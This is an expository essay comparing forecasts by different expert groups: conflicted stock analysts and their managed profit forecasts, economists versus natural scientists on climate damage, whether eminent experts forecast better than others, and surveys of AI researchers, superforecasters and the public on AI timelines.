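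The profit forecasts for the current year and the next were almost the same. The growth forecasts differed slightly, implying profits about 2% higher after five years, and the investment advice differed a great deal. Lin and McNichols point out that the gap was widest where investors would find it hardest to prove an analyst wrong. Anyone can check a profit forecast against the company's accounts within a year or two, but a "buy" recommendation often has no deadline or target.

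A selection effect could produce the same gap if companies choose banks whose analysts already like them. The analysts would then be sincere. Some evidence supports this, since the underwriters' analysts were already more favourable three years before the share sale, by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.5 points in the six months before the sale and had shrunk to 0.1 two years after it. Strategic analysts would become more favourable as the sale approached, but the same pattern would appear if companies picked their bank when its analyst was most enthusiastic.

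To separate the two explanations, Lin and McNichols looked at how share prices moved in the three days around each recommendation. After a "hold" from an unaffiliated analyst, the shares fell by about 0.7% relative to those of companies of similar size. After a "hold" from the lead underwriter's analyst, they fell by about 2.8%. Investors apparently took the underwriter's "hold" to mean "sell". If the underwriter's analysts were sincerely too optimistic about everything, investors should have discounted their "buy" advice too, but they did not. Lin and McNichols conclude that the analysts deliberately avoided saying "sell". The evidence is indirect, however, because share prices reflect what investors thought of the analysts, and investors may have been wrong.

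Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, approach the same question by comparing the recommendations and profit forecasts that analysts issue at the same time. Analysts who sincerely favor a stock should be optimistic in both, while those who distort on purpose can limit their optimism to whichever one benefits them. The ordinary profit forecasts and glowing recommendations in the table fit deliberate distortion better, although an analyst could honestly expect average profits for the next two years and excellent ones later.

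### How much the advice cost investors

Lin and McNichols found that investors who followed the underwriters' advice did no worse than those who followed other analysts. Michaely and Womack found a large difference for newly listed companies. They studied 391 companies that listed in 1990 and 1991, which received 214 "buy" recommendations in their first year. In the year after a recommendation, shares recommended by the lead underwriter's analyst did 5.3% worse on average than those of companies of similar size, while shares recommended by other analysts did 13.1% better. Allowing for the company's size, industry and time on the market narrows the gap from 18 percentage points to about 16.

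An analyst's bias may have more influence on recommendations for new companies because they have a short public record. The underwriters' analysts also tended to recommend shares that had fallen over the previous 30 trading days, by 1.6% on average, while other analysts recommended shares that had risen by 4.1%. Michaely and Womack suggest that the underwriters were trying to prop up the price.

Differences in ability cannot explain these results, because 12 of 14 large banks gave better advice about companies that other banks had brought to the market than about their own. If each bank had been equally likely to do better on either kind, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in 100 tries. But the comparison does not show whether the analysts were insincere. They may have become attached to companies they had helped to launch, or given too much weight to the original price. An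 analyst who thought a share was worth $18 at its launch may sincerely believe it is a bargain at $14.

Michaely and Womack admit that they cannot conclusively tell these explanations apart, so they asked 26 finance professionals to choose between two of them. Twenty-three chose deliberate conflict of interest, including ten of the 13 investment bankers, who had reason to prefer the more innocent answer. However, honest attachment was not one of the options, and the respondents may only have been repeating what they had read in the press.

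Later research suggests that comparing underwriters' analysts with other analysts may understate the effect of the conflict of interest, because the "unaffiliated" analysts may also be trying to please the company. Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* that a bank may hope to win a company's business even if it has none yet. In Europe, the optimism extended to profit forecasts. *Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* finds that underwriters' analysts gave higher profit forecasts for their banks' clients than for other companies. Unlike the American comparison, this one compares different companies, so some of the difference may reflect the companies themselves.

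The best evidence of deliberate distortion came from investigators who could look inside the banks. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) reports that a legal investigation of ten large American brokerages found many cases in which analysts had given in to pressure from their firms' investment bankers. The firms settled for $1.4 billion. A rule introduced in 2003 requires American analysts to certify that their reports reflect their personal views.

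### Forecasts that start too high and end too low

Analysts can sometimes please a company with a low profit forecast. Shortly before a company announces its results, its managers prefer a forecast slightly below the true figure, because investors reward companies that beat expectations and punish those that fall short. Suppose a company will earn $1.00 a share. Analysts might forecast $1.10 a year before the announcement, $1.04 six months before and $0.99 in the final weeks. The company then beats the final forecast by a cent, even though it earned less than analysts originally expected.

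Richardson and colleagues studied American profit forecasts from 1984 to 2001 and found that the median forecast a year before the announcement was too high in every period they examined. It then fell steadily. In the 1980s it stayed too high until the announcement, but from 1992 onwards it fell below the actual result in the last two or three months. The final median error after 1992 was only one cent a share.

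The change coincided with stronger incentives for managers. Companies were paying them more in share options, and from 1991 a new rule allowed them to sell shares as soon as they exercised an option, instead of waiting six months. Most companies also began to bar insiders from trading shortly before results, so managers usually sold just after an announcement, when a good surprise would raise the price.

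Richardson and colleagues tested the link on 53,653 quarterly results, using directors' and officers' trades in their own company's shares over the following 20 trading days. Companies had met or beaten the final forecast 66% of the time when these insiders sold more than they bought, and 54% of the time otherwise. The difference remained after allowing for the company's size, growth and profitability. Companies about to issue new shares were also more likely to beat the forecast.

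Managers may sell after a pleasant surprise, which would produce the same difference without any manipulation. Richardson and colleagues therefore looked at quarters in which the first forecast had been too high. The final forecast had become low enough to beat in 27% of the quarters after which insiders sold, and in 21% of the rest. This gap is smaller but harder to explain by luck. The role of insiders' sales is still uncertain, because companies that only just met the forecast show signs of having guided analysts downwards, but no sign of having done so more when their managers were selling.

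Feng and McVay (2010) found that analysts who wanted to please a company's managers gave the managers' guidance more weight than its usefulness justified when revising short-term forecasts before share sales and other events that could bring in business. Their forecasts became less accurate, but on average their banks won more of the underwriting. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that analysts kept their profit forecasts low enough to beat by leaving out some good news, which they told clients about in the text of their reports and reflected in their share-price targets. Because the same analysts knew the good news and left it out of their forecasts, this finding separates belief from strategy better than any comparison between groups can.

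It also means that a commercial stake does not make a group consistently optimistic or pessimistic. The same analysts, with the same employer, can publish forecasts that are too high in January and too low in December, because the company they cover wants something different by then. A motive for caution therefore proves nothing by itself about a group such as the wind turbine manufacturers. A researcher who collected only the January or only the December profit forecasts would also misjudge the analysts' general outlook.

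## Climate damage estimates by economists and natural scientists

Forecasts of the economic damage from climate change give the percentage by which world output will fall short of what it would have been without warming. Unlike profits, this loss can't be looked up later, because nobody will observe the economy without warming. Even in 2090, researchers will have to estimate it. Economists and natural scientists have disagreed about its size since at least the early 1990s.

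### Nordhaus's survey of 19 experts

The economist William Nordhaus surveyed 19 people, including himself, about damage from climate change. *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus, 1994) calls both the range of their estimates and the difference between disciplines "enormous". According to a critical review, *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021), the panel consisted of ten economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists and engineers. Eight of the economists worked mainly outside environmental economics.

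Respondents estimated the loss of world output under three scenarios: warming of 3°C by 2090, 6°C by 2175 and 6°C by 2090. They gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for each. *Climate Change Policy* (Roughgarden and Schneider, 1999) reprints 18 people's answers for the two 2090 scenarios, along with averages by discipline. It doesn't identify each respondent's discipline, but only one combination of respondents reproduces the natural scientists' averages, and only one reproduces the environmental economists'. The table relies on these inferred groups.

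| Group | People | Average best guess, 3°C by 2090 (range) | Average best guess, 6°C by 2090 (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 2 | 13.0% (5–21%) | 38.5% (15–62%) |
| Environmental economists | 3 | 6.6% (1.5–16.3%) | 13.3% (4–30%) |
| Everyone else, mostly mainstream economists | 13 | 1.4% (0–3%) | 5.5% (0.8–20%) |

(Roughgarden and Schneider print 3.9% as the last group's average for 6°C. This is probably a mistake, because the 13 answers average 5.5% and the damage curve they fitted to the group implies about 6%.)

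The natural scientists therefore expected about nine times the mainstream group's loss at 3°C and seven times its loss at 6°C. Writers often cite the survey as showing a 20- to 30-fold gap, and Keen and colleagues say that scientists expected damages 30 times as large as the mainstream economists did. That figure cannot come from the best guesses for 2090, because even if the eight mainstream economists had given the eight lowest answers for 3°C, their average would have been 0.8% and the gap less than 16-fold. Keen and colleagues quote a sentence by Nordhaus about the potential for a "calamitous outcome", so the 30-fold ratio probably compares the groups' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. A scientist who puts that chance at 15% and an economist who puts it at 0.5% differ 30-fold, but their best guesses for the loss may be much closer.

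The natural scientists' average comes from only two people, who answered 5% and 21%. A third refused to answer, objecting that a single global temperature gives too little information about the climate to support an economic estimate. The environmental economists' average depends heavily on one answer of 16.3%, since the other two answered 1.5% and 1.9%, much like the mainstream group. Keen and colleagues wrongly infer that the only three respondents who expected a loss above 3% in the first scenario were the three climate scientists. One of those scientists gave no answer, and the 16.3% came from an environmental economist.

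The gap at 3°C is still unlikely to be due to chance. Both natural scientists gave a higher best guess than any of the 13 people in the mainstream group. If discipline made no difference, the two natural scientists would have a 1 in 105 chance of giving the two highest answers among the 15.

The survey's overall result depends heavily on how one combines the answers. For 3°C of warming, the median loss is 1.9% and the average is 3.6%. Nordhaus also used an average that left out the three highest and three lowest answers, which comes to 1.8%. Roughgarden and Schneider point out that this method excluded every natural scientist. They also put the natural scientists' best guesses into DICE, Nordhaus's model for weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided. The optimal carbon tax was then about six times as high as with Nordhaus's own damage estimate.

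### Larger surveys and a smaller gap

*The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck, 2018) compared the disciplines with a much larger sample. In early 2016 Pindyck, an economist, contacted 6,833 people who had written highly cited publications on climate change. About 14.6% responded, but only about 9% gave usable answers. They estimated how much lower world output would be in 2066 and 2150 if governments did nothing more to cut emissions. They also gave the probability that the loss in 2066 would reach 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

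Pindyck used the answers to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm, in today's money, from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide. He divided the value of ruling out a loss of 20% or more by the total cut in emissions that respondents thought this would require, whereas the usual method simulates the effect of one extra ton. The table shows the averages of the individual results.

| | Economists | Climate scientists |
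|---|---|---|
| People | 113 | 220 |
| Most likely loss in 2066 | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Most likely loss in 2150 | 29.0% | 31.5% |
| Social cost of carbon, per ton | $174 | $316 |

The climate scientists' expected loss was 1.4 times the economists' in 2066 and almost the same in 2150. The gap in the social cost of carbon is wider because that figure depends mainly on the probability of extreme losses. Different views about how much the future matters don't explain the gap, since Pindyck discounted everyone's losses at 3% a year.

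Even the direction of the gap is uncertain. Pindyck also fitted a single probability curve to all the answers from each group, using 157 economists and 307 climate scientists. One type of curve gives $149 for economists and $200 for scientists. Another, which allows for more extreme losses, gives $348 and $270. Both fit the answers about equally well. (These figures use each group's own average discount rate, which was lower for economists and so raised their result.)

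Estimates differed more clearly by respondents' confidence than by their discipline. For respondents who rated their confidence in their probabilities at least 3 out of 5, the three curves Pindyck fitted give $108–138, compared with $209–295 for the full sample. The confident respondents' most likely losses were similar to those of other respondents, but they usually saw less chance of an extreme loss.

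The gap fell from ninefold to 1.4-fold partly because Nordhaus and Pindyck surveyed different kinds of economists. Pindyck's economists had all published influential work on climate change, while most of Nordhaus's specialised in something else. Among Nordhaus's respondents, the gap between natural scientists and environmental economists was only twofold.

Economists who study the climate also seem to expect more damage than Nordhaus's panel did. In 2015 the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University, surveyed economists who had published on climate change, and 365 of 1,103 replied. On average they expected 3°C of warming by 2090 to cost about 10% of output, a higher figure than 16 of the 18 people in Nordhaus's survey gave. In the institute's later survey (2021), 738 of 2,169 economists replied, and they expected a loss of about 5% by 2075 if warming continued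 at its current pace. The earlier date could explain the lower figure.

Non-response could have distorted all these results. Pindyck suspects that people with strong views were more likely to answer, and that some may have exaggerated to influence policy. The survey was confidential, so he could not compare those who replied with those who did not.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed further. A February 2026 report by the University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, describes climate damage as "structural and compounding – not marginal". Its authors spoke to 60 climate scientists, according to Down To Earth's *Climate risks far exceed what traditional economic models assume, new report warns*, but do not seem to have asked a matching group of economists the same questions. According to Common Dreams,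 one author told the Guardian that some economic models show a 10% loss at 3–4°C of warming, while physical climate scientists expect the economy and society to stop functioning as we know them.

Economists also disagree widely among themselves. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) compares statistical studies under the same assumptions about future growth and warming. Their average estimates of the loss of American output in 2100 range from 0.4% to 3.4%. The highest is more than eight times the lowest, a gap nearly as large as the one between disciplines in Nordhaus's survey.

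### Exposed industries, adaptation and tipping points

Many economists expected small losses because most modern work takes place indoors. In *To Slow or Not to Slow* (1991), Nordhaus estimated that highly sensitive industries such as farming and forestry produced about 3% of American output, moderately sensitive industries produced 10%, and industries that climate change would barely affect produced the other 87%. If the highly sensitive industries lost a fifth of their production, national output would fall by 0.6%. Nordhaus put the measurable loss from 3°C of warming at about 0.25% of American income, then raised it to around 1% to allow for effects he had left out, an adjustment he called "purely ad hoc".

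People can also adapt by growing different crops or importing what they no longer grow. The economists surveyed in 2021 expected less damage if warming was slower or society richer, since both would make adaptation easier. Economic models that let prices and trade adjust generally produce smaller loss estimates than models that only add up the damage to each industry.

Keen and colleagues reply that floods and wildfires damage factories and offices too, that extreme heat could make some cities uninhabitable, and that every industry needs food and energy. An industry's share of output is also a poor measure of how much harm losing it would do. Halving the production of industries that supply 3% of output would be counted as a 1.5% loss of total output, but if those industries produced food, the consequences would be far worse.

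They also reject a common argument that people can adapt to warming, which is that Alaska and Maryland are about equally rich despite very different temperatures. Both states can buy grain from Iowa, but trade would protect them less if warming also damaged Iowa's harvests. Comparing places today may therefore reveal little about the effects of a change that affects the whole world.

Natural scientists put more weight on tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. A 2008 review led by Timothy Lenton concluded that several systems could reach such a point this century, and put the threshold for the Greenland ice sheet at 1–2°C of warming. Nordhaus left tipping points out of DICE's damage formula, saying the same review had found no critical ones within 300 years unless warming reached at least 3°C. Keen and colleagues, including Lenton,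 object that 300 years is roughly how long the ice would take to melt after passing the threshold, not how long it would take to reach it.

An earlier version of Nordhaus's DICE model included one catastrophe, the collapse of the Atlantic current system that helps keep western Europe mild. In the model, a collapse would cut world output by 25–30%, but its probability was only 0.6% with 3°C of warming in 2090. Even so, this risk made up about half of the total estimated damage at 3°C. When other researchers put climate scientists' probabilities for tipping points into DICE, the social cost of carbon rose more than eightfold.

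Economists and natural scientists may agree about the damage from ordinary warming and disagree mainly about the chance of a few disasters. Natural scientists know more about how likely those disasters are, and economists know more about what they would cost, so neither group is expert in both. In 2017 Nordhaus and a colleague reviewed 27 studies and estimated losses of about 2% of income at 3°C of warming and 8% at 6°C. They found no sharp threshold in the estimates, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because most such studies leave out tipping points.

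### Different questions behind the same percentage

Some of the gap may come from what respondents counted as a loss. In Nordhaus's survey, people who expected more damage also tended to place a larger share of it outside the national accounts, which omit things without a market price, such as the survival of a species. If two people expect the same events, including a 2% cut in ordinary output, but only one adds 6% for extinctions and early deaths, that person's estimate will be four times the other's. One economist in the survey gave no weight to the existence of species, saying "I don't care about ants except for drugs." Measurement can't settle such disagreements because they are about values.

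Pindyck told respondents to count ecosystem destruction, social unrest, illness and death as damage, which may be one reason the disciplines' estimates were closer in that survey. But he suspects that some respondents overlooked or misunderstood the instruction, and that non-economists may not have known what national output normally includes.

Respondents may also have measured the loss from different baselines. Pindyck asked them to assume that output would grow by 2% a year without climate change, which would make it 2.7 times as large after 50 years. Output would still be 2.4 times as large after the climate scientists' 12.1% loss, and 2.5 times as large after the economists' 8.6% loss. Anyone who expected the world economy of 2066 to be smaller than today's should have given a loss of at least 63%. A scientist who expected severe hardship but answered 20% may have been thinking of a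 fall from the present level, as in a recession.

Pindyck's respondents may also have assumed different amounts of warming, because he specified only that governments would take no further action, whereas Nordhaus gave respondents a temperature. In the larger sample, climate scientists expected emissions to grow by 2.4% a year under Pindyck's assumption, while economists expected 2.0%. Over 50 years, total emissions would be about 11% higher at the scientists' rate than at the economists'. The scientists' higher damage estimates may therefore come partly from a forecast about energy use, on which they have no obvious advantage. A survey could separate these disagreements by asking everyone to estimate emissions, warming, physical damage and its monetary value in turn.

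## Whether eminent experts forecast more accurately than others

In most tests using questions with checkable answers, eminent experts did about as well as their less eminent colleagues. Researchers cannot make the same comparison with climate damage estimates, because nobody can check those against outcomes.

### Predicting how hard people will work

The most detailed test used a deliberately dull task. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, recruited 9,861 people through a website for small paid jobs and had them alternate between pressing the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, earning a point for each alternation. Everyone received $1, and 18 versions of the instructions offered different additional motives. Workers averaged 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with 10 cents per 100 points. Other versions delayed the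 bonus, made it a lottery, gave it to charity, or simply mentioned that many people had scored over 2,000.

DellaVigna and Pope showed those three results to 314 economists and psychologists and asked them to predict the average score in each of the other 15 versions. Of these experts, 208 gave a full set of forecasts. Five respondents, drawn at random, could each earn up to $1,000, depending on their accuracy.

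The typical expert missed by 169 points per version, when the actual scores averaged 1,941. The average of all 208 forecasts missed by 93 points and beat 96% of the individual experts, because individual errors partly cancelled out. The largest shared mistake was for a bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points, where the experts forecast 1,657 points on average and workers scored 1,883.

In the key-pressing study, anyone who averaged the three known results and predicted 1,908 points for every version would have missed by 129 points, less than the typical expert. The average forecast of just five experts typically missed by 114 points, and averaging helped more than choosing a better individual would have. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, found across five studies that 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted no better, and often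 worse, than rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect".

### Rank, citations and field

Senior academics did slightly worse than junior ones. Full professors' errors were 16 points larger than assistant professors', and associate professors' were 24 points larger. Both gaps shrank after allowing for citations, field and experience with the website, and what remained could be due to chance. Prominent experts did not rush the survey, so a lack of time does not explain their results.

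The evidence on citations is less precise. The least-cited experts were the most accurate, but in DellaVigna and Pope's regression, moving from the least-cited tenth of the experts to the most-cited tenth could plausibly make the error anywhere from 31 points smaller to 52 points larger. Highly cited experts could therefore still have a modest advantage, though not a large one.

Knowledge of the specific subject made no visible difference either. Psychologists and behavioural economists were about equally accurate, as were experts who had used the website in their own research and those who hadn't. Having written a paper on the motive in question, such as charitable giving, reduced the error by at most 9 points.

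The experts wrongly predicted that the 15 most-cited among them would forecast better than the rest and that doctoral students would forecast worse. Organisers who ask specialists to name the leading people in a field rely on similar beliefs.

### Experts, students and online workers

DellaVigna and Pope also gave the survey to students and to workers from the same website. The table shows how far each group's forecasts were from the actual scores and how well the forecasts ranked the 15 versions. A rank correlation of 1 means the forecast order matched the actual order exactly, and 0 means the two were unrelated.

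| Group | People | Typical individual's error | Error of the group's average | Individual rank correlation | Rank correlation of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 208 | 169 | 93 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Doctoral students | 147 | 168 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 158 | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 160 | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Online workers | 762 | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

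Doctoral students in economics forecast as accurately as professors. Online workers were much less accurate, and missed by more than the 224 points expected from random guesses between 1,500 and 2,200. Yet they ranked the versions about as well as the experts did, and their average forecast ranked the versions almost perfectly. They mainly erred by predicting too little effort in every version, perhaps because the sliders on the form started at the left.

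Whether the experts were better therefore depends on what the forecast is for. A manager who wants to know which bonus works best could ask the online workers. A government budgeting for a subsidy needs an accurate forecast of the level, and the academics forecast levels clearly better than the online workers did.

Undergraduates were individually less accurate than experts, but their average forecast was slightly more accurate than the experts' average. A survey reports a combined figure, so its accuracy depends mostly on the errors that respondents share. Choosing individually more accurate respondents helps little if averaging would have removed other respondents' extra errors anyway.

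### Standing among colleagues

Citations and job titles are only rough measures of standing. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) measured standing directly at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, with 123 specialists in fields such as public health, quarantine and frog biology. After short introductions, participants rated how well they and each of the others would do on a test. They then answered its five to ten factual questions, discussed the answers and gave a second, private estimate.

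Participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings correlated at 0.85, and people with more years of experience received higher ratings. The ratings were much less closely related to accuracy. After discussion, higher-rated people were more accurate in five of the six workshops, with correlations of up to 0.47, but none of these correlations was statistically significant.

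Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance, but their data are also consistent with higher-rated experts being slightly more accurate. Each of their six workshops was too small to detect a slight advantage. With 20 people, a correlation must exceed 0.44 to be statistically significant. Pooling the workshops gives a correlation of about 0.18 between rating and accuracy, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.36. At 0.18, the higher-rated of two experts would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time.

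*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a later test with 76 participants, found no clear difference in accuracy by academic title, type of employer or age. It found some evidence that people with at least one publication gave ranges that better reflected their real uncertainty.

### Fame and political forecasts

Famous experts may even forecast less accurately than others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions about politics and economics for almost 20 years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The project included 284 experts, according to Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, and 82,361 forecasts, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Participants saw three possible outcomes, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and divided ten points among them according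 to how likely each seemed, as described in Collins's *Expert Political judgment*.

Among the experts Tetlock studied, the more famous ones forecast less accurately than the unknown ones. On average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing. An article from Marquette University Law School quotes Tetlock's finding that doctorates, profession, experience and access to classified information made "virtually no difference".

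Overconfidence could make famous experts' forecasts less accurate than their colleagues' even if both groups know equally much. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of surviving. An expert who says 60% can expect a score of 0.24, while one who says 90% can expect 0.33. The second expert can expect a worse score than someone who always answers 50%, despite knowing which outcome is more likely.

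The link between fame and inaccuracy may be a selection effect, because journalists and television bookers prefer experts who tell a strong, coherent story. These experts are often what Tetlock calls "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock says that hedgehogs make more than their share of the most spectacular correct predictions but are clearly less accurate on average. An expert who became famous for one such prediction may therefore be a poor choice for a survey.

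Tetlock's result on fame is weak evidence about the leading experts in the 2015 wind survey, because specialists chose them, not television bookers.

### Scientific standing in other forecasting tests

One study did find a small advantage for eminent scientists. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees whether other laboratories could repeat published experiments on mice. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five repeats with known results did.

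Researchers with a higher h-index, a measure based on how many of their papers are cited often, had slightly better Brier scores (a correlation of 0.15). But they may only have been more sceptical. When every replication fails, the most pessimistic forecasters are bound to look the most accurate, just as the optimists did when wind costs fell.

Cancer researchers were barely more accurate overall than trainees. They were more optimistic about experiments close to their own work, giving at least a 75% chance of success in 63% of those forecasts, compared with 51% of their other forecasts. Tichy's self-rated top experts were similarly optimistic about their own topics.

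*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* found no evidence that more experienced participants, who had more publications and knew more statistics, predicted the results of 29 repeated studies better than less experienced participants did.

Subject knowledge did help in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts* (2023), which covered trends such as political polarisation, prejudice and well-being. On average, social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecast of 802 members of the public, but those with scientific expertise in the topic did better. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a record of publications on the topic was associated with accuracy, while confidence in one's own expertise was not. This is a reason to avoid selecting experts by self-rating alone, the method used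 in the Austrian foresight survey.

A researcher who has published on polarisation probably knows how quickly it has changed in the past. There is no similar record for key-pressing for charity, which may be why having published on the topic didn't make forecasts more accurate in that experiment.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), the largest recent comparison, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the relevant field did not improve accuracy. People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate.

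### Why technology forecasts might be different

Comparing only highly qualified people can understate the value of expertise. DellaVigna and Pope drew up their list of experts mostly from conference programmes and similar lists, and left out graduate students and anyone neither of them had a connection to. Suppose standing and accuracy correlate at 0.3 across a whole profession. In a group whose standing varies only half as much, the correlation would be about 0.15, and a sample of 208 would have only about a 60% chance of detecting it.

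This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because doctoral students did as well as the professors. It may matter more for the wind surveys, where the "other" respondents were also experts. Participants in the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues varied much more, from novices to people with 50 years of experience, and peer ratings there showed signs of a modest advantage.

Eminence may also help more when it gives experts information that others lack, such as the prices in recent contracts. In the key-pressing study, everyone had the same instructions and the same three results, and the experts took about 21 minutes on average. The leading experts' greater accuracy on offshore wind in the 2015 survey may have come from inside information, or it may have been luck.

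Eminent experts' experience could do little to improve their long-range forecasts, because the results take so long to arrive. Burgman and colleagues point out that experience improves judgement where feedback is quick and clear, as in weather forecasting, where the outcome is known within days. Someone who forecast the 2050 cost of wind power in 2015 has to wait 35 years. Engineers and executives usually earn their standing by designing turbines or running companies, so they can become eminent without learning whether their long-range forecasts were accurate.

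## AI forecasts by specialists, company staff, superforecasters and the public

Some long-range forecasts about AI can already be checked, because AI has passed several milestones that forecasters expected around 2030, 2040 or 2050. Researchers have also asked AI specialists, superforecasters and the public many of the same questions. Their answers show how the groups differ and, in a few cases, which group was more accurate.

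### Predictions from before today's AI systems

The oldest comparisons are out of date, but they show how much an "expert" date could depend on the mix of experts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected public predictions of when machines would match human intelligence. In *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, AI Impacts sorted those made since 2000 by the predictor's field. The median date was 2033 for researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. It was 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, notes that the balance between AGI researchers and other AI researchers could shift the experts' median by about two decades.

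The 2101 figure means little, because the futurists and "everyone else" together numbered only twelve. The predictions also spanned at least 12 years, and people who volunteer a date in public tend to expect human-level AI sooner than people chosen for a survey.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) avoided these problems in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* by asking four groups the same question in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

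| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in AGI conferences | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Participants in a conference on the theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The AGI researchers were again the most optimistic, but by at most ten years. The most-cited researchers gave the same 50% date as the members of a national association, and so showed no sign of the optimism that set leading experts apart in the wind surveys. The median for all 170 people was 2040, the same as for the AGI group, which supplied 42% of the replies.

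A much wider gap appeared in 2016, when Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had recently published at two leading AI conferences. Those with a first degree from Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those with a first degree from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. A difference in basic expertise is unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups had published at the same conferences. Grace and colleagues found a significant difference in the same direction in 2022 and 2023, so the gap was not a fluke.

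### AI researchers in 2023, and the ones who did not reply

For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at six leading venues the year before, offering $50 for a reply. They heard from 2,778 people, 15% of those they reached. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Respondents with a first degree from Asia still expected this 11 years sooner than everyone else did.

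Neither a respondent's citations nor their years in the field had a significant effect on the expected date. Researchers in industry and academia gave the same median chance, 5%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future. Industry researchers gave a slightly higher median chance of an "extremely good" result for humanity, at 12.75% compared with 10% in academia.

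Respondents who had thought a lot about extinction from AI gave it a median chance of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the subject may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have thought about it more.

Non-response could still have hidden a difference between industry and academia. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were only 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee, which implies a response rate of about 9%. For people with at least 1,000 citations the figure was 69%, and for people in Asia it was 84%. (In the journal version of the paper, Grace and colleagues describe most groups as replying at similar rates, which fits the figure for Asia better than the one for industry.)

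Under-representation shifts a forecast only if the missing people would have answered differently. Suppose half of all invitees had Asian degrees and replied at 84% of the average rate. They would make up 42% of respondents, and an 11-year difference between their forecasts and everyone else's would move the average date by less than a year. The shortage of industry researchers also seems to have had little effect, since those who replied gave much the same answers as academics. This assumes that the industry researchers who didn't reply would have answered similarly. Staff at the leading laboratories, who know of unreleased systems and may not be free to discuss them, could easily differ.

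The wording of the question mattered far more than any of these traits. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could fully take over every occupation. The first group gave a 50% chance by 2047 and the second by 2116, although an occupation is arguably just a set of tasks. This 69-year gap makes it risky to compare groups across surveys that define the milestone differently.

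### One panel for experts, superforecasters and the public

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) asks everyone the same questions, so their forecasts can be compared directly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and began surveying its 339 experts in 2025. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. In the first three surveys, the differences between these groups were small and rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

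The public expected clearly less. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, and the median member of the public thought 10%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, experts expected AI to score 75% by 2030 and the public expected 50%. (The experts' figure for work hours appears as 80% in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which is probably a mistake, because the report gives the same 10% for the public.)

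Individual experts differed from one another much more than the groups did. The top quarter of experts forecast that drugs discovered with AI would account for more than half of the 2040 revenue from newly approved American drugs, while the bottom quarter forecast less than 10%. Across all the questions that allowed for uncertainty, disagreement between individuals accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. The forecasts of ten people drawn from LEAP would therefore depend more on which individuals were drawn than on whether they were economists or computer scientists.

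In the eighth survey, from April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

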